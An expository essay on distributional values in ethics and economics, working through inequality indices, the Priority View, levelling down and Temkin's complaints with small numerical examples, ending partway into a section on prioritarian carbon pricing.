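# Values that belong to distributions: inequality, priority, group fairness, and identified versus statistical lives

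## What does it mean for a value to belong to a distribution?

A distributional value depends on how welfare, treatment or risk is spread across a group of people, and not only on how much there is. Inequality is the most familiar example. Others are the fairness of a lending rule to different groups of applicants, and the difference many people see between a danger to one known person and the same expected harm spread among thousands of strangers. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied these values, often under different names.

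A welfare distribution is a list of how well off each member of a population is. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara might each have a welfare of 6 in one outcome, written (6, 6, 6), and have 2, 6 and 10 in another, written (2, 6, 10). The total is 18 in both. Ben has 6 either way, so he cannot tell from his own life which outcome he is in. Ann, at 2, can rule out the first outcome, but she cannot tell from her level alone whether her society is unequal, since she would also have 2 in (2, 2, 2). Whether welfare is equal can only be seen from the full list.

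Many people think (6, 6, 6) is better. The largest body of related evidence concerns money, not welfare. *Fairness Across the World*, published in September 2026 by the economist Ingvild Almås and colleagues, studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the economy*, two real workers earned the same small sum on an online platform, and a $6 bonus went either to the more productive one or to one chosen at random. Participants acted as spectators, and the researchers measured how much inequality they would tolerate. The source of the inequality mattered substantially more to them than the cost of redistribution. Majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came by chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study.

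So the three numbers leave out how Cara got to 10, which most people care about. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture on what egalitarians believe, the philosopher Derek Parfit sets this aside by assuming that nobody in his examples deserves more than anyone else or has a prior claim to more. The same assumption holds for Ann, Ben and Cara.

### What the numbers assume

The example also needs welfare to be comparable between people. If Ann rates her life more harshly than Cara does, Ann's 2 might be Cara's 6, and the apparent inequality would only reflect a difference in how they rate their lives. Parfit also assumes equal units, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Without this assumption, he points out, nobody could ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The units therefore cannot be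 dollars, because a dollar usually benefits a poor person more. Someone who cared only about total welfare could still prefer equal incomes for that reason.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) makes this assumption for life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. When people answer the question twice, the paper notes, their answers vary by similar amounts all along the scale, which suggests even spacing. The paper also argues that life satisfaction would not correlate substantially with people's circumstances and behaviour if its levels were not roughly comparable. This is decent support for rough comparability, which is enough for the examples here.

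Ann's 2 already includes any harm she suffers from envying Cara or from Cara's power over her. The remaining question is whether the pattern is bad apart from its effects. Parfit isolates this question with his Divided World, in which two halves of humanity are separated by an ocean and do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The first state has the higher average. Anyone who thinks it worse because of its inequality cannot appeal to envy or domination, since the two halves have no contact.

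### Four conditions, tried on three people

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from (2, 6, 10) to (3, 6, 10) is a Pareto improvement. Moving from (2, 6, 10) to (6, 6, 6) is not, because Cara loses 4, and neither is the reverse, because Ann loses 4. The Pareto test therefore doesn't settle the choice between those two distributions. It does constrain egalitarians in other cases. Moving from (2, 6, 10) to (2, 6, 11) is a Pareto improvement but increases inequality, so a person who favors every Pareto improvement can give inequality only limited weight.

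Anonymity is the condition that an outcome's value doesn't change when people swap positions, so (2, 6, 10) and (10, 6, 2) are equally good. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) builds this condition into its definition of a population, which gives only the number of people at each welfare level. (An axiology is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse.) In this form, (6, 6, 6) becomes "three people at 6", and (2, 6, 10) becomes "one person each at 2, 6 and 10". This description leaves out who is at each level, and therefore anything that depends on identity, such as group membership or whose life was known to be in danger.

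Separability is the condition that people unaffected by a choice can be ignored when comparing its outcomes. Ben has 6 either way, so the only question is whether (6, 6) is better than (2, 10) for Ann and Cara. The answer must be the same whether Ben has 1 or 1,000.

On an additive view, each person contributes a value of their own and the total is the sum of these contributions:

V = f(Ann's welfare) + f(Ben's welfare) + f(Cara's welfare)

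The function f turns a person's welfare into a contribution. If f leaves welfare as it is, the result is the utilitarian total, and both outcomes score 18. If f is the square root, (6, 6, 6) scores about 7.35 and (2, 6, 10) about 7.03, because raising someone from 2 to 6 adds more to the sum than raising someone from 6 to 10. Any additive view is separable, since Ben's term is the same in both outcomes and cancels. Showing that a separable view is additive requires further assumptions. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), these are anonymity, the Pareto principle, a ranking of every pair of outcomes, and continuity, which roughly means no sudden jumps in value.

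Separability usually fails in egalitarian views. In one that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, the value of a distribution is total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. To calculate the penalty, the average gap between each person's welfare and the welfare of everyone in the population, themselves included, is added up across people and multiplied by a constant. The constant must stay below one half, or some Pareto improvements would count as losses. With a constant of 0.3, (6, 6, 6) scores 18 and (2, 6, 10) scores 14.8.

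For this pair, the even split between Ann and Cara ranks higher whatever Ben's level is. But his level does matter if the choice is between giving Ann and Cara (6, 6) and giving them (4, 9), even though neither option affects him.

| Ben's welfare | Score if Ann and Cara get (6, 6) | Score if they get (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 20.4 | 20.6 |

The even split is better when Ben is at the bottom but worse when he is at the top, because raising the total then also brings Ann and Cara, taken together, closer to him. The square-root view and the plain total both rank (4, 9) slightly higher in both rows.

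### A weak and a strong sense

A value can therefore be "distribution-level" in two senses. In the weak sense, it depends on more than the total. In the strong sense, it cannot be split into individual contributions that each depend only on that person's own situation. The square-root view is distribution-level only in the weak sense, while the view that subtracts a penalty for gaps is distribution-level in both.

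People use the word "egalitarian" for either sense, which causes confusion. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that many so-called egalitarian positions are compatible with the central tenet of non-egalitarianism. Survey evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. They set the step from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. The sum of square roots nearly fits these answers. Applied to Ann, Ben and Cara, it favours (6, 6, 6). But respondents didn't choose between whole distributions, and one who gives extra weight to Ann's gain may be thinking only of how low Ann is, not of the distance between her and Cara. The answers support a distributional value in the weak sense but leave open whether it is also distributional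 in the strong sense.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 300 UK adults choices under uncertainty and found much stronger aversion to inequality than Layard and Oparina did. Layard and Oparina put the two results on one scale. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 on their own data, but only between 2 and a little over 12 on the data from the 2025 study, depending on the method. In Layard and Oparina's survey, people who said the question made no sense to them showed no aversion to inequality, while those who found it completely clear showed more than the overall median.

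Average welfare is 6 in both of the original outcomes, so it does not reflect the inequality. But it is distribution-level in the strong sense when the number of people can vary, because an added person's contribution depends on how well off the others are. Adding a fourth person at 5 lowers the average of (6, 6, 6) but raises the average of (2, 2, 2).

The main values in this field fall into place as follows:

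- The utilitarian total is distribution-level in neither sense.
- Priority for the worse off is distribution-level in the weak sense only, because a person's weight depends on their own absolute level and on nobody else's.
- Inequality is distribution-level in both senses, since it consists of gaps between people.
- Group fairness is distribution-level in the strong sense when it concerns rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants a lender turns down in each group, and it also needs group labels that an anonymous distribution lacks.
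- Concern for identified lives is distribution-level at least in the weak sense, since it can separate two policies with the same expected number of deaths, and whether it is so in the strong sense depends on whether its object is a particular person or the way risk lies across everyone.

### Categories that can move

Anyone who wants to act on these values needs some picture of who there is, how they are doing and what an action would change. Researchers who study artificial agents call an agent's internal picture of this kind a world model. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the core of a world model is predicting the next state from the current state and an action. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory stress that the true state is mostly hidden, so the model must also estimate the current state. They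 concede that researchers do not agree on a definition, and they trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. The idea therefore applies to people as well as machines.

The Shanghai team also describe a world model as a compression made with limited computing resources. Compression can discard information that matters to a value. For example, an agent whose model kept only average welfare would represent (6, 6, 6) and (2, 6, 10) as the same state, so it could not prefer one to the other.

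An agent also states its goals in categories that come from its model of the world, and these can change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to temperature, which refers to the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The agent still has the same goal, but it has lost the terms in which that goal made sense, so it needs to translate the goal before it can plan again.

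An aggregate can change even when the people it covers stay well defined and their welfare stays the same, because it also depends on how they are grouped. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have welfare levels of 2, 6 and 10. If Ann is in one district and Ben and Cara are in another, the district averages are 2 and 8. If Ben is in a district of his own and Ann and Cara share the other, both averages are 6. For an agent that cares about inequality between districts, the first grouping is a serious problem and the second is no problem at all.

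Grill, a philosopher, defended a view on which the value of a population is the sum of the average welfare of each birth cohort. Tarsney and colleagues reply with a case in which the first cohort has two people, with welfare levels of 21 and 31, and the second has one person, at 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. Now delay the birth of the person at 21 until the second period, and make all three people worse off by 1. The first cohort's average is now 30 and the second's is 15, for a sum of 45. Both averages have risen even though everyone is worse off. Tarsney and colleagues consider this decisive because they think individuals matter at the most basic level and birth cohorts do not. The objection is hard to answer for someone who wants to maximise cohort averages, but it has less force against someone who looks at group averages only for signs that a person has been treated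 unfairly.

Who is included in the population also matters. On a separable view, learning about more people never requires an agent to rerank its options if its choice does not affect those people. Under the egalitarian score above, learning about them can change the ranking. Suppose an agent knows only about Ann and Cara. Giving them (6, 6) scores 12 and giving them (4, 9) scores 11.5, so the even split ranks higher. When the agent learns that Ben exists, at 10, the order reverses, even though the choice does not affect Ben and the agent has learned nothing new about Ann or Cara. Parfit thinks the natural scope for someone who holds inequality to be bad in itself is everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers, but no agent has ever had a complete list of those people.

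## How is inequality measured?

An egalitarian who wants to subtract a penalty for inequality needs a numerical measure of how unequal a distribution is. Economists have proposed many such measures, and they can rank the same two societies differently. Most of this work concerns income, so suppose (2, 6, 10) lists the incomes of Ann, Ben and Cara. The arithmetic is the same for welfare.

### From a curve to an index

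The Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905, plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on up to everyone. In this small society, Ann is the poorest third and has 2 of the 18 units, or 11%. Ann and Ben, the poorest two thirds, together have 44%. The curve is a straight diagonal line if all incomes are equal and sags below that line if they are not.

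The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It can also be worked out from the gaps between people. With n people, incomes x₁ to xₙ and a mean income of μ:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²μ)

The gaps in (2, 6, 10) are 4, 4 and 8. Counting each gap twice gives a sum of 32, and dividing by 2n²μ, which is 108, gives a Gini of about 0.296. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, considers the Gini's simple meaning a compelling argument for it. The Gini is the expected gap between two people picked at random, scaled by the mean. The egalitarian score that gave (2, 6, 10) a value of 14.8 equals total welfare × (1 − 0.6 × Gini).

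The econometrician Henri Theil took his index, published in 1967, from information theory:

Theil = (1/n) × sum of (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ)

Ben is at the mean and contributes nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Ann contributes −0.366 and Cara 0.851, and a third of their sum is about 0.162. One advantage of this index is that it splits exactly into inequality within groups and between them.

The British economist Anthony Atkinson added a parameter, ε, for how averse to inequality the person doing the measuring is:

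Atkinson = 1 − [(1/n) × sum of (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the index uses the formula's limit, which is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. For 2, 6 and 10, the geometric mean is the cube root of 120, about 4.93, and the ordinary mean is 6, so the index is about 0.178.

The Gini and Theil indices have different scales, so the higher Gini value here does not indicate more inequality than the Theil value does. The useful comparisons are between two distributions on the same index.

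### What the indices leave out

All three indices satisfy the same four axioms. Anonymity means that an index doesn't depend on who has which income. Replication invariance means that it doesn't depend on population size, so copying every person to get (2, 2, 6, 6, 10, 10) leaves it unchanged. This makes it easier to compare countries as different in size as Iceland and India. Scale invariance means that an index depends only on people's shares of total income, not on the total itself.

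The fourth axiom, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, requires an inequality index to fall whenever a richer person gives income to a poorer one and the gift is smaller than the gap between them. The index must fall regardless of the incomes of the rest of the population.

This rules out some natural candidates. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, tested the mean deviation, which is the average distance of incomes from the mean. He noted that a tax on people just above the mean could pay for "additional comforts for millionaires" without changing the mean deviation, as long as the tax pushed nobody below the mean. The income share of the top 5%, which news reports often cite, also stays the same when money moves from the poorest people to the middle. The standard deviation and the Gini both pass Dalton's test.

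### Does doubling every income change inequality?

Scale invariance is more open to dispute. Doubling everyone's income gives (4, 12, 20). The Gini is still 0.296, but the gap between Ann and Cara grows from 8 to 16, and an absolute measure such as the standard deviation doubles. Adding 6 to each original income instead gives (8, 12, 16), which leaves the standard deviation unchanged and halves the Gini.

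Dalton thought that doubling all incomes reduces inequality. He defined inequality as the welfare people would have if income were split equally, divided by the welfare they actually have. If welfare is the logarithm of income, this ratio is 1.12 for (2, 6, 10) and 1.09 for (4, 12, 20). Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, leans toward the view that doubling all incomes makes inequality worse. On a scale-invariant index, a society with people at 1 and 10 is as unequal as one with people at 100 and 1,000. Temkin agrees that being 9 units behind is worse for someone at 1 than for someone at 100, but denies that it is 100 times worse. If a gap's badness is proportional to its size, it follows that the richer society, whose gap is 100 times as large, has the worse inequality.

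Part of this dispute is about units. Dalton noted that counting British incomes in shillings instead of pounds would not make the country more equal. Cowell finds scale invariance attractive for currency conversions but less so for real growth, since people might judge the same income shares differently in a poor society and a prosperous one. I don't think any formula can settle whether scale invariance should hold for real growth.

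Relative indices raise a further difficulty for welfare because they need a true zero. If a survey relabelled its 0–10 scale of life satisfaction as 1–11, (2, 6, 10) would become (3, 7, 11) and the Gini would fall from 0.296 to 0.254, although nobody's life had changed. Absolute measures avoid this problem because they need only equal units.

### Atkinson's argument

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini objected to Dalton's approach in 1921. He wrote that Italian methods estimated the inequality of incomes and wealth, not of economic welfare. On this view, an index simply describes the incomes. Atkinson (1970) rejected this view in *On the measurement of inequality*. According to *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright, 2017), he argued that every measure of inequality rests on some concept of social welfare, and that economists should attend to that concept.

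An inequality index has to weigh changes in one part of the distribution against changes in another. Suppose Ann has 2, Ben has 6 and Cara has 10, and Ann and Cara each give 1 to Ben, leaving them with 1, 8 and 9. Ann's gift increases inequality and Cara's reduces it. The two gifts cancel exactly in the Gini, which stays at 0.296, because it weights a transfer by the number of ranks between giver and receiver, whatever their incomes. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 rises from 0.178 to 0.307 because it gives much more weight to Ann's loss. In most countries, incomes are packed most densely around the middle, so a given income gap spans more ranks there, and Atkinson showed that the Gini is especially sensitive to transfers in that part of the distribution. The incomes do not determine which weighting is right, so anyone who relies on the Gini is accepting its weighting, perhaps without noticing.

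Atkinson's remedy was to state the judgement openly. The equally distributed equivalent income is the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. For incomes of 2, 6 and 10, and an inequality aversion of ε = 1, it is 4.93. Someone with this aversion would let total income fall from 18 to about 14.8 to have it shared equally, and the index, 0.178, is the fraction they would give up. They would give up 8.6% with ε = 0.5, which corresponds to adding up the square roots of incomes, and 34.8% with ε = 2.

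To help people choose a value of ε, Atkinson proposed a leaky-bucket thought experiment, which *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) recommends to students. The bucket carries a small sum from Cara, who has 10, to Ann, who has 2, and some leaks out on the way. With ε = 1, the transfer is worth making if less than 80% leaks out. With ε = 0.5, the limit is about 55%. According to the paper, even professional economists still report results with completely inappropriate values of ε.

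The economist Amartya Sen credited Atkinson with reviving a basically utilitarian perspective. *Inequality and economics* (2017), a tribute from the cross-national income data centre LIS, replies that Atkinson's formulation is not inherently utilitarian. The function applied to each income can represent how an observer ranks distributions rather than how much people enjoy their money, and that observer may give priority to the worse off.

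LIS also notes that any social welfare function can be converted into an index and any index into a welfare function. For the Gini, one such conversion gives an equally distributed equivalent of μ × (1 − Gini), or 4.22 for (2, 6, 10). The welfare function behind Atkinson's index is additive and the one behind the Gini is not, a difference that is not visible in the indices themselves. Only the Gini's welfare function is therefore distribution-level in the strong sense.

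### When Lorenz curves cross

Some distributions can be compared without choosing an index. If Cara gives 1 to Ann, the result is (3, 6, 9), and its Lorenz curve lies above the old one everywhere between the two ends. Atkinson proved that, when two distributions have the same mean, the one with the higher curve has greater welfare under every additive welfare function in which extra income adds to welfare, but adds less the more a person has. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, call the result surprising, since economists had seen the curve mainly as a descriptive device. Every index that satisfies the transfer principle also ranks the distribution with the higher curve as more equal.

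When the curves cross, this agreement can break down. In (1, 8, 9) the poorest third has 6% of the income and the poorest two-thirds have 50%. In (3, 3, 12) the figures are 17% and 33%.

| Index | (2, 6, 10) | (1, 8, 9) | (3, 3, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Theil | 0.162 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.178 | 0.307 | 0.206 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.348 | 0.596 | 0.333 |

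The Gini index ranks (3, 3, 12) as more unequal than (1, 8, 9), the Atkinson index ranks them the other way round, and the Theil index gives an exact tie. Changing the Atkinson index's parameter ε can also reverse a ranking. With ε = 1, (2, 6, 10) is more equal than (3, 3, 12), but with ε = 2 it is less equal, because a higher ε gives more weight to the poorest person.

Further assumptions settle some of these cases. Atkinson's *More on the measurement of inequality* (2008, written in 1973) uses third-order stochastic dominance, which roughly adds the assumption that a transfer matters more the lower in the distribution it happens. This is enough to rank (2, 6, 10) above (1, 8, 9), which have the same Gini coefficient, but not to rank (1, 8, 9) against (3, 3, 12).

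### One country, several stories

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes several of these measures, and they can move in opposite directions on the same data. Between 2019 and 2020, the Gini rose slightly, from 0.465 to 0.469 (less than 1%), while the income share of the top 5% fell slightly, from 22.7% to 22.5%. The mean logarithmic deviation, a relative of the Theil index that responds strongly to low incomes, rose by 7.5%.

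The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported no significant change in the Gini index from 2023 to 2024, while Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* put the top tenth's share of income in 2024 at its highest since 2000. The two reports used data from different agencies, so the choice of index explains at most part of the difference.

The Inquirer also reports that, adjusted for inflation, pretax income rose from $193,700 in 2009 to $251,000 in 2024 for the richest tenth of households, and from $17,060 to $19,900 for the lowest earners. The ratio between the two grew by 11%, and the gap in dollars by 31%. In 2025, according to Equitable Growth (2026), real income grew by 1.5% for the poorest fifth of households and by 2.1% overall. The poorest fifth fell further behind even though its income rose, so someone concerned only with the absolute level of that income would count the year as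 an improvement.

Global figures show how little the Gini reflects wealth at the very top. The richest tenth of people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. The report itself, from the World Inequality Lab, adds that the top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half. These shares imply a Gini for wealth of at least 0.76. Redistributing all the wealth of those 60,000 people to everyone else, in proportion to what they already own, would lower this minimum only to about 0.75.

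### Complaints

Temkin thinks such conflicts come from the idea of inequality itself. In his account, people who are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own have a complaint, and the inequality of a situation depends on these complaints. But there are several ways to measure complaints and several ways to combine them. *Complaints and inequality* (Cowell and Ebert 2002) builds on this account, and its published version lists the main reference points Temkin considers: the best-off person, everyone who is better off, and the average.

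Suppose ten people each have either 2 or 10, and compare societies in which one, five or nine of them have 2.

| Measure | One has 2 | Five have 2 | Nine have 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worse-off person's complaint, adding the gaps to everyone better off | 72 | 40 | 8 |
| Total of those complaints | 72 | 200 | 72 |
| Total complaint, counting only the gap to the best-off person | 8 | 40 | 72 |
| Gini | 0.078 | 0.333 | 0.257 |

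Temkin finds something plausible in each pattern. The first row fits the thought that it is especially unfair to single out a few people, as a bully does. He suspects this is one reason people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, who are half the population. The third row fits the common view that medieval Europe, with a few nobles and a mass of serfs, was among the most unequal societies in history. The Gini follows the second row, since it equals the total of those complaints divided by n²μ. Temkin argues that inequality has at least twelve such aspects.

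Lifting four of the nine poor people from 2 to 10 harms nobody, but it moves society from the last column to the middle one, where the Gini is higher. This consequence dismays him, though he would still support the change for reasons other than equality.

Temkin also rejects replication invariance, because if it is bad for one person to be unfairly worse off, it should be worse for two. He doubts that only lifetime totals matter. He imagines two equally deserving servants of God, one blessed and one wretched for 40 years, who then trade places for the next 40. Their lives are equal overall, but he thinks an egalitarian could still object.

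Those who want a single index can reply that a complicated idea may still be measurable. Cowell and Ebert show that a small set of axioms captures Temkin's principles and yields a new class of indices, related to familiar measures of poverty and deprivation. In *Measuring inequality by counting 'complaints'*, Devooght (2002) used questionnaires to see which of nine aspects of inequality appealed to students. A considerable majority gave answers consistent with measuring complaints relative to the average and adding them up, with extra weight for larger ones.

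This reply shows that complaints can be made precise, but the axioms do not determine the reference point, and what most students find intuitive is weak evidence about which complaints matter. Dalton advised looking for agreement among several measures, at least while statistics remained poor. That works well when Lorenz curves do not cross. It cannot settle whether having one poor person in a group of ten is worse than having nine, because the measures give different rankings there for the same reasons that people disagree.

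## Is priority for the worse off a concern about distribution?

Temkin's complaints are comparative, since nobody has one unless someone else is better off. But a person can prefer (6, 6, 6) to (2, 6, 10) simply because Ann is badly off, so a gain to her matters more than an equal gain to Cara. Parfit calls this the Priority View. He thinks it differs from equality, although writers often treat the two as the same.

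Parfit's main example comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with one healthy child and one disabled child. Moving to the city would get the disabled child some treatment, while moving to a suburb would give the healthy child a larger benefit. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, assign numbers to the case. In the city, the healthy child has a lifetime welfare of 60 and the disabled child 39. In the suburb, they have 70 and 30, so the suburb has the higher total. Nagel wrote that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, because helping the worse-off child is more urgent. Parfit asks whether it would be just as urgent if that child had no sibling. He suspects Nagel would say yes, in which case the urgency cannot depend on the sibling being better off.

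Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on the Priority View, a benefit to Ann matters more because her absolute level is low, whether or not Cara exists.

### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster turns (2, 6, 10) into (2, 2, 2). Ben and Cara lose, and Ann gains nothing. On the egalitarian score that subtracts a penalty for gaps, value falls from 14.8 to 6, so the disaster is bad overall. But the penalty of 3.2 has disappeared, so the view also implies that the disaster made things better in one respect. Many people cannot believe this, and their complaint is called the levelling-down objection. In the usual, harsher example, some people are blind, and the view implies that it would be in one way better if everyone else went blind too.

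Saying that equality is only one value among several does not answer the objection. As Parfit (2012) points out in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, a theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. He thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

Parfit calls egalitarians Moderates if they think levelling down is always worse on balance. He rejects the common objection that their view is trivial because the badness of inequality never outweighs the losses when nobody benefits from removing it. If nobody loses, inequality can grow a lot only if someone gains a lot. If everyone starts at 100, raising half the population to 101 adds a little inequality and a little welfare, and raising them to 200 adds much more of both. A Moderate can accept all such changes and still object when half rise to 200 and the other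 half fall to 70, even though the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose.

Another option is to stop claiming that inequality makes outcomes worse. On what Parfit calls the deontic view, people should sometimes aim for equality for another reason, such as a right to equal shares. This avoids the objection, but a deontic egalitarian cannot say that the unequal state of the Divided World is worse than the equal one, because nobody there has done anything wrong. Similarly, if a gust of wind scatters goods unequally just as someone is about to hand out equal shares, some deontic views imply that there is no reason to collect them and start again.

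### Temkin's defence

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is unfair, and so in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind. He would not blind anybody, because other things matter besides fairness.

He traces much of the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He argues that the Slogan is false, first by comparing an afterlife in which saints and sinners get what they deserve with one in which the saints do just as well but the sinners do better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, yet most people would find something bad about it. In another example, a generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children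 later, who would be different people. Using up the resources is better for the parents and not worse for the children they have, who would otherwise never exist, but it still seems the worse policy.

Temkin also takes up the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians (supporters of the Priority View) cannot consistently appeal to the spirit of the Slogan. They think giving Ann one unit improves the outcome more than giving Cara one unit, even though Ann would benefit no more than Cara would. So they too believe that the goodness of an outcome depends on more than the sum of what is good for people.

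Parfit replies that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. He allows that keeping a promise might make an outcome better even if it benefits nobody. The objection needs only the narrower judgement that nothing is better when everyone suffers misfortunes that leave them equally badly off. Temkin regards this judgement as just an insistent denial of what egalitarians believe. His reply seems too quick, since his own case of the saints and sinners also rests on a judgement about an example. The Slogan is too doubtful to use as a refutation of egalitarianism, but people who see nothing good in levelling down still have some reason to prefer priority. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, by contrast, think levelling down clearly removes an unfairness.

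### The sum of f(welfare)

Otsuka and Voorhoeve define prioritarianism by three claims: each person's welfare has diminishing marginal moral value, this value doesn't depend on how anyone else fares, and we ought to maximise its total. The total, V, is therefore the sum of f(welfare) over everyone, as on any additive view. The function f is increasing, so extra welfare always adds value, and concave, so it adds less the more a person already has. Tarsney and Thomas let f be a straight line as a limiting case, which makes the utilitarian total a special case of prioritarianism, but f must be strictly concave to give real priority to the worse off.

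The sum of square roots is one such view. Like any additive view, it is separable, but it can rank distributions differently from the total. In Nagel's case, it ranks the city (13.99) above the suburb (13.84), while the total ranks the suburb higher. Levelling (2, 6, 10) down to (2, 2, 2) lowers the score from 7.03 to 4.24, and no term in the sum increases.

Parfit grants that the priority view has a built-in bias towards equality, because moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the weighted sum of welfare, provided the two don't swap places. He is willing to call the view egalitarian in a looser, "non-relational" sense. Temkin thinks it leaves out what egalitarians care about. It counts enormous gains for the very best off as an improvement as long as no one else loses. Some egalitarians also feel guilt or shame about being much better off than others.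 A prosperous prioritarian can regret that other people have so little, but has no reason to regret being ahead of them.

### The same ranking for different reasons

The Atkinson index can be applied to welfare instead of income. With ε = 0.5, for n people with an average welfare of μ, it is built from the same square roots as the prioritarian sum:

Atkinson = 1 − (V/n)² / μ

If two populations have the same size and the same total, they have the same n and μ, so the one with the higher V always has the lower index. A prioritarian who maximises V and an egalitarian who minimises the index therefore rank every such pair alike, but for different reasons. The prioritarian is concerned that some people are at a low level, while the egalitarian is concerned that some are lower than others.

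The prioritarian sum and the inequality index can rank distributions differently when totals differ. Suppose Ann is at 2 and Cara rises from 2 to 6. The prioritarian sum goes up by about 1.04 whatever Ben's level is. If Ben is at 2, the index rises from 0 to 0.071, because Cara is now better off than the other two. If Ben is at 10, it falls from 0.146 to 0.086. The index is therefore not separable, although the sum used to calculate it is.

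Economists noticed this tension before philosophers had settled on names for the two views. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, Atkinson and the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm independently proposed sums of this kind for income, and both considered them egalitarian. Sen suggested in 1973 that the function should apply to welfare, and said that egalitarians need not accept separability. In 1989 the philosopher John Broome argued that they should reject it, because accepting it shows a lack of concern for how people fare compared with others.

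### What f needs

When the number of people is fixed, the utilitarian total gives the same ranking wherever the zero of the welfare scale is, but the ranking from a prioritarian sum can change with the zero. For example, if the prioritarian sum adds the square roots of two people's welfare, (1, 9) and (4, 4) tie at 4. If the scale is relabeled so that every number is one higher, the same lives become (2, 10) and (5, 5), and the unequal outcome ranks higher, by 4.58 to 4.47. If every number is one lower instead, they become (0, 8) and (3, 3), and the equal outcome ranks higher, by 3.46 to 2.83. Someone who uses the square root therefore has to say which life counts as zero and defend that choice.

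Changing the size of the unit is less of a problem. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, note that multiplying all welfare levels by a positive constant leaves every ranking unchanged only if f has the form Atkinson used:

f(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln(w) if γ = 1

Here γ is a positive number that sets the strength of priority. A small gain to Ann, at 2, counts (10/2)^γ times as much as the same gain to Cara, at 10. That is 2.2 times for γ = 0.5 (which gives the same rankings as the square root), 5 times for γ = 1 and 25 times for γ = 2. This weighting works like Atkinson's leaky bucket, except that the bucket now carries welfare. A person's weight grows without limit as their welfare approaches zero, so the zero point is where priority becomes absolute.

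No observation can reveal the right γ. Parfit says that people must use their judgement. He treats Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst-off group however small its gain, as an extreme version of prioritarianism. Prioritarians must also decide whether to judge how well off someone is over their whole life or now. Parfit asks whether to treat a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich or to subsidise seaside holidays for the poor, when the treatment would bring little relief and everyone involved would prefer a holiday. Giving priority to people whose lives are worse favours the holidays. Someone who would still relieve the pain first holds a different view, which gives priority to urgent needs.

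A more basic doubt is whether f is needed. If a unit of welfare for Ann adds more value than a unit for Cara, perhaps Ann's unit was the bigger benefit, and the prioritarian is a utilitarian who has measured welfare badly. Parfit answers that this objection would also defeat egalitarians, since they too say that a smaller benefit can do more good. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that the size of a benefit can be distinguished from the good it does. The assumption is safest where something other than f, such as people's choices between gambles, fixes the units of welfare.

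### A price for carbon

Adler and colleagues applied the formula to the social cost of carbon, which is the loss of present consumption that would be as bad for social welfare as emitting one more ton of CO2. The Obama administration used such a figure to assess major regulations. Economists usually calculate it from a utilitarian sum that discounts the welfare of later generations. Adler and colleagues compared this with an undiscounted prioritarian sum, using a model of the climate and economy that divides the world into regions.

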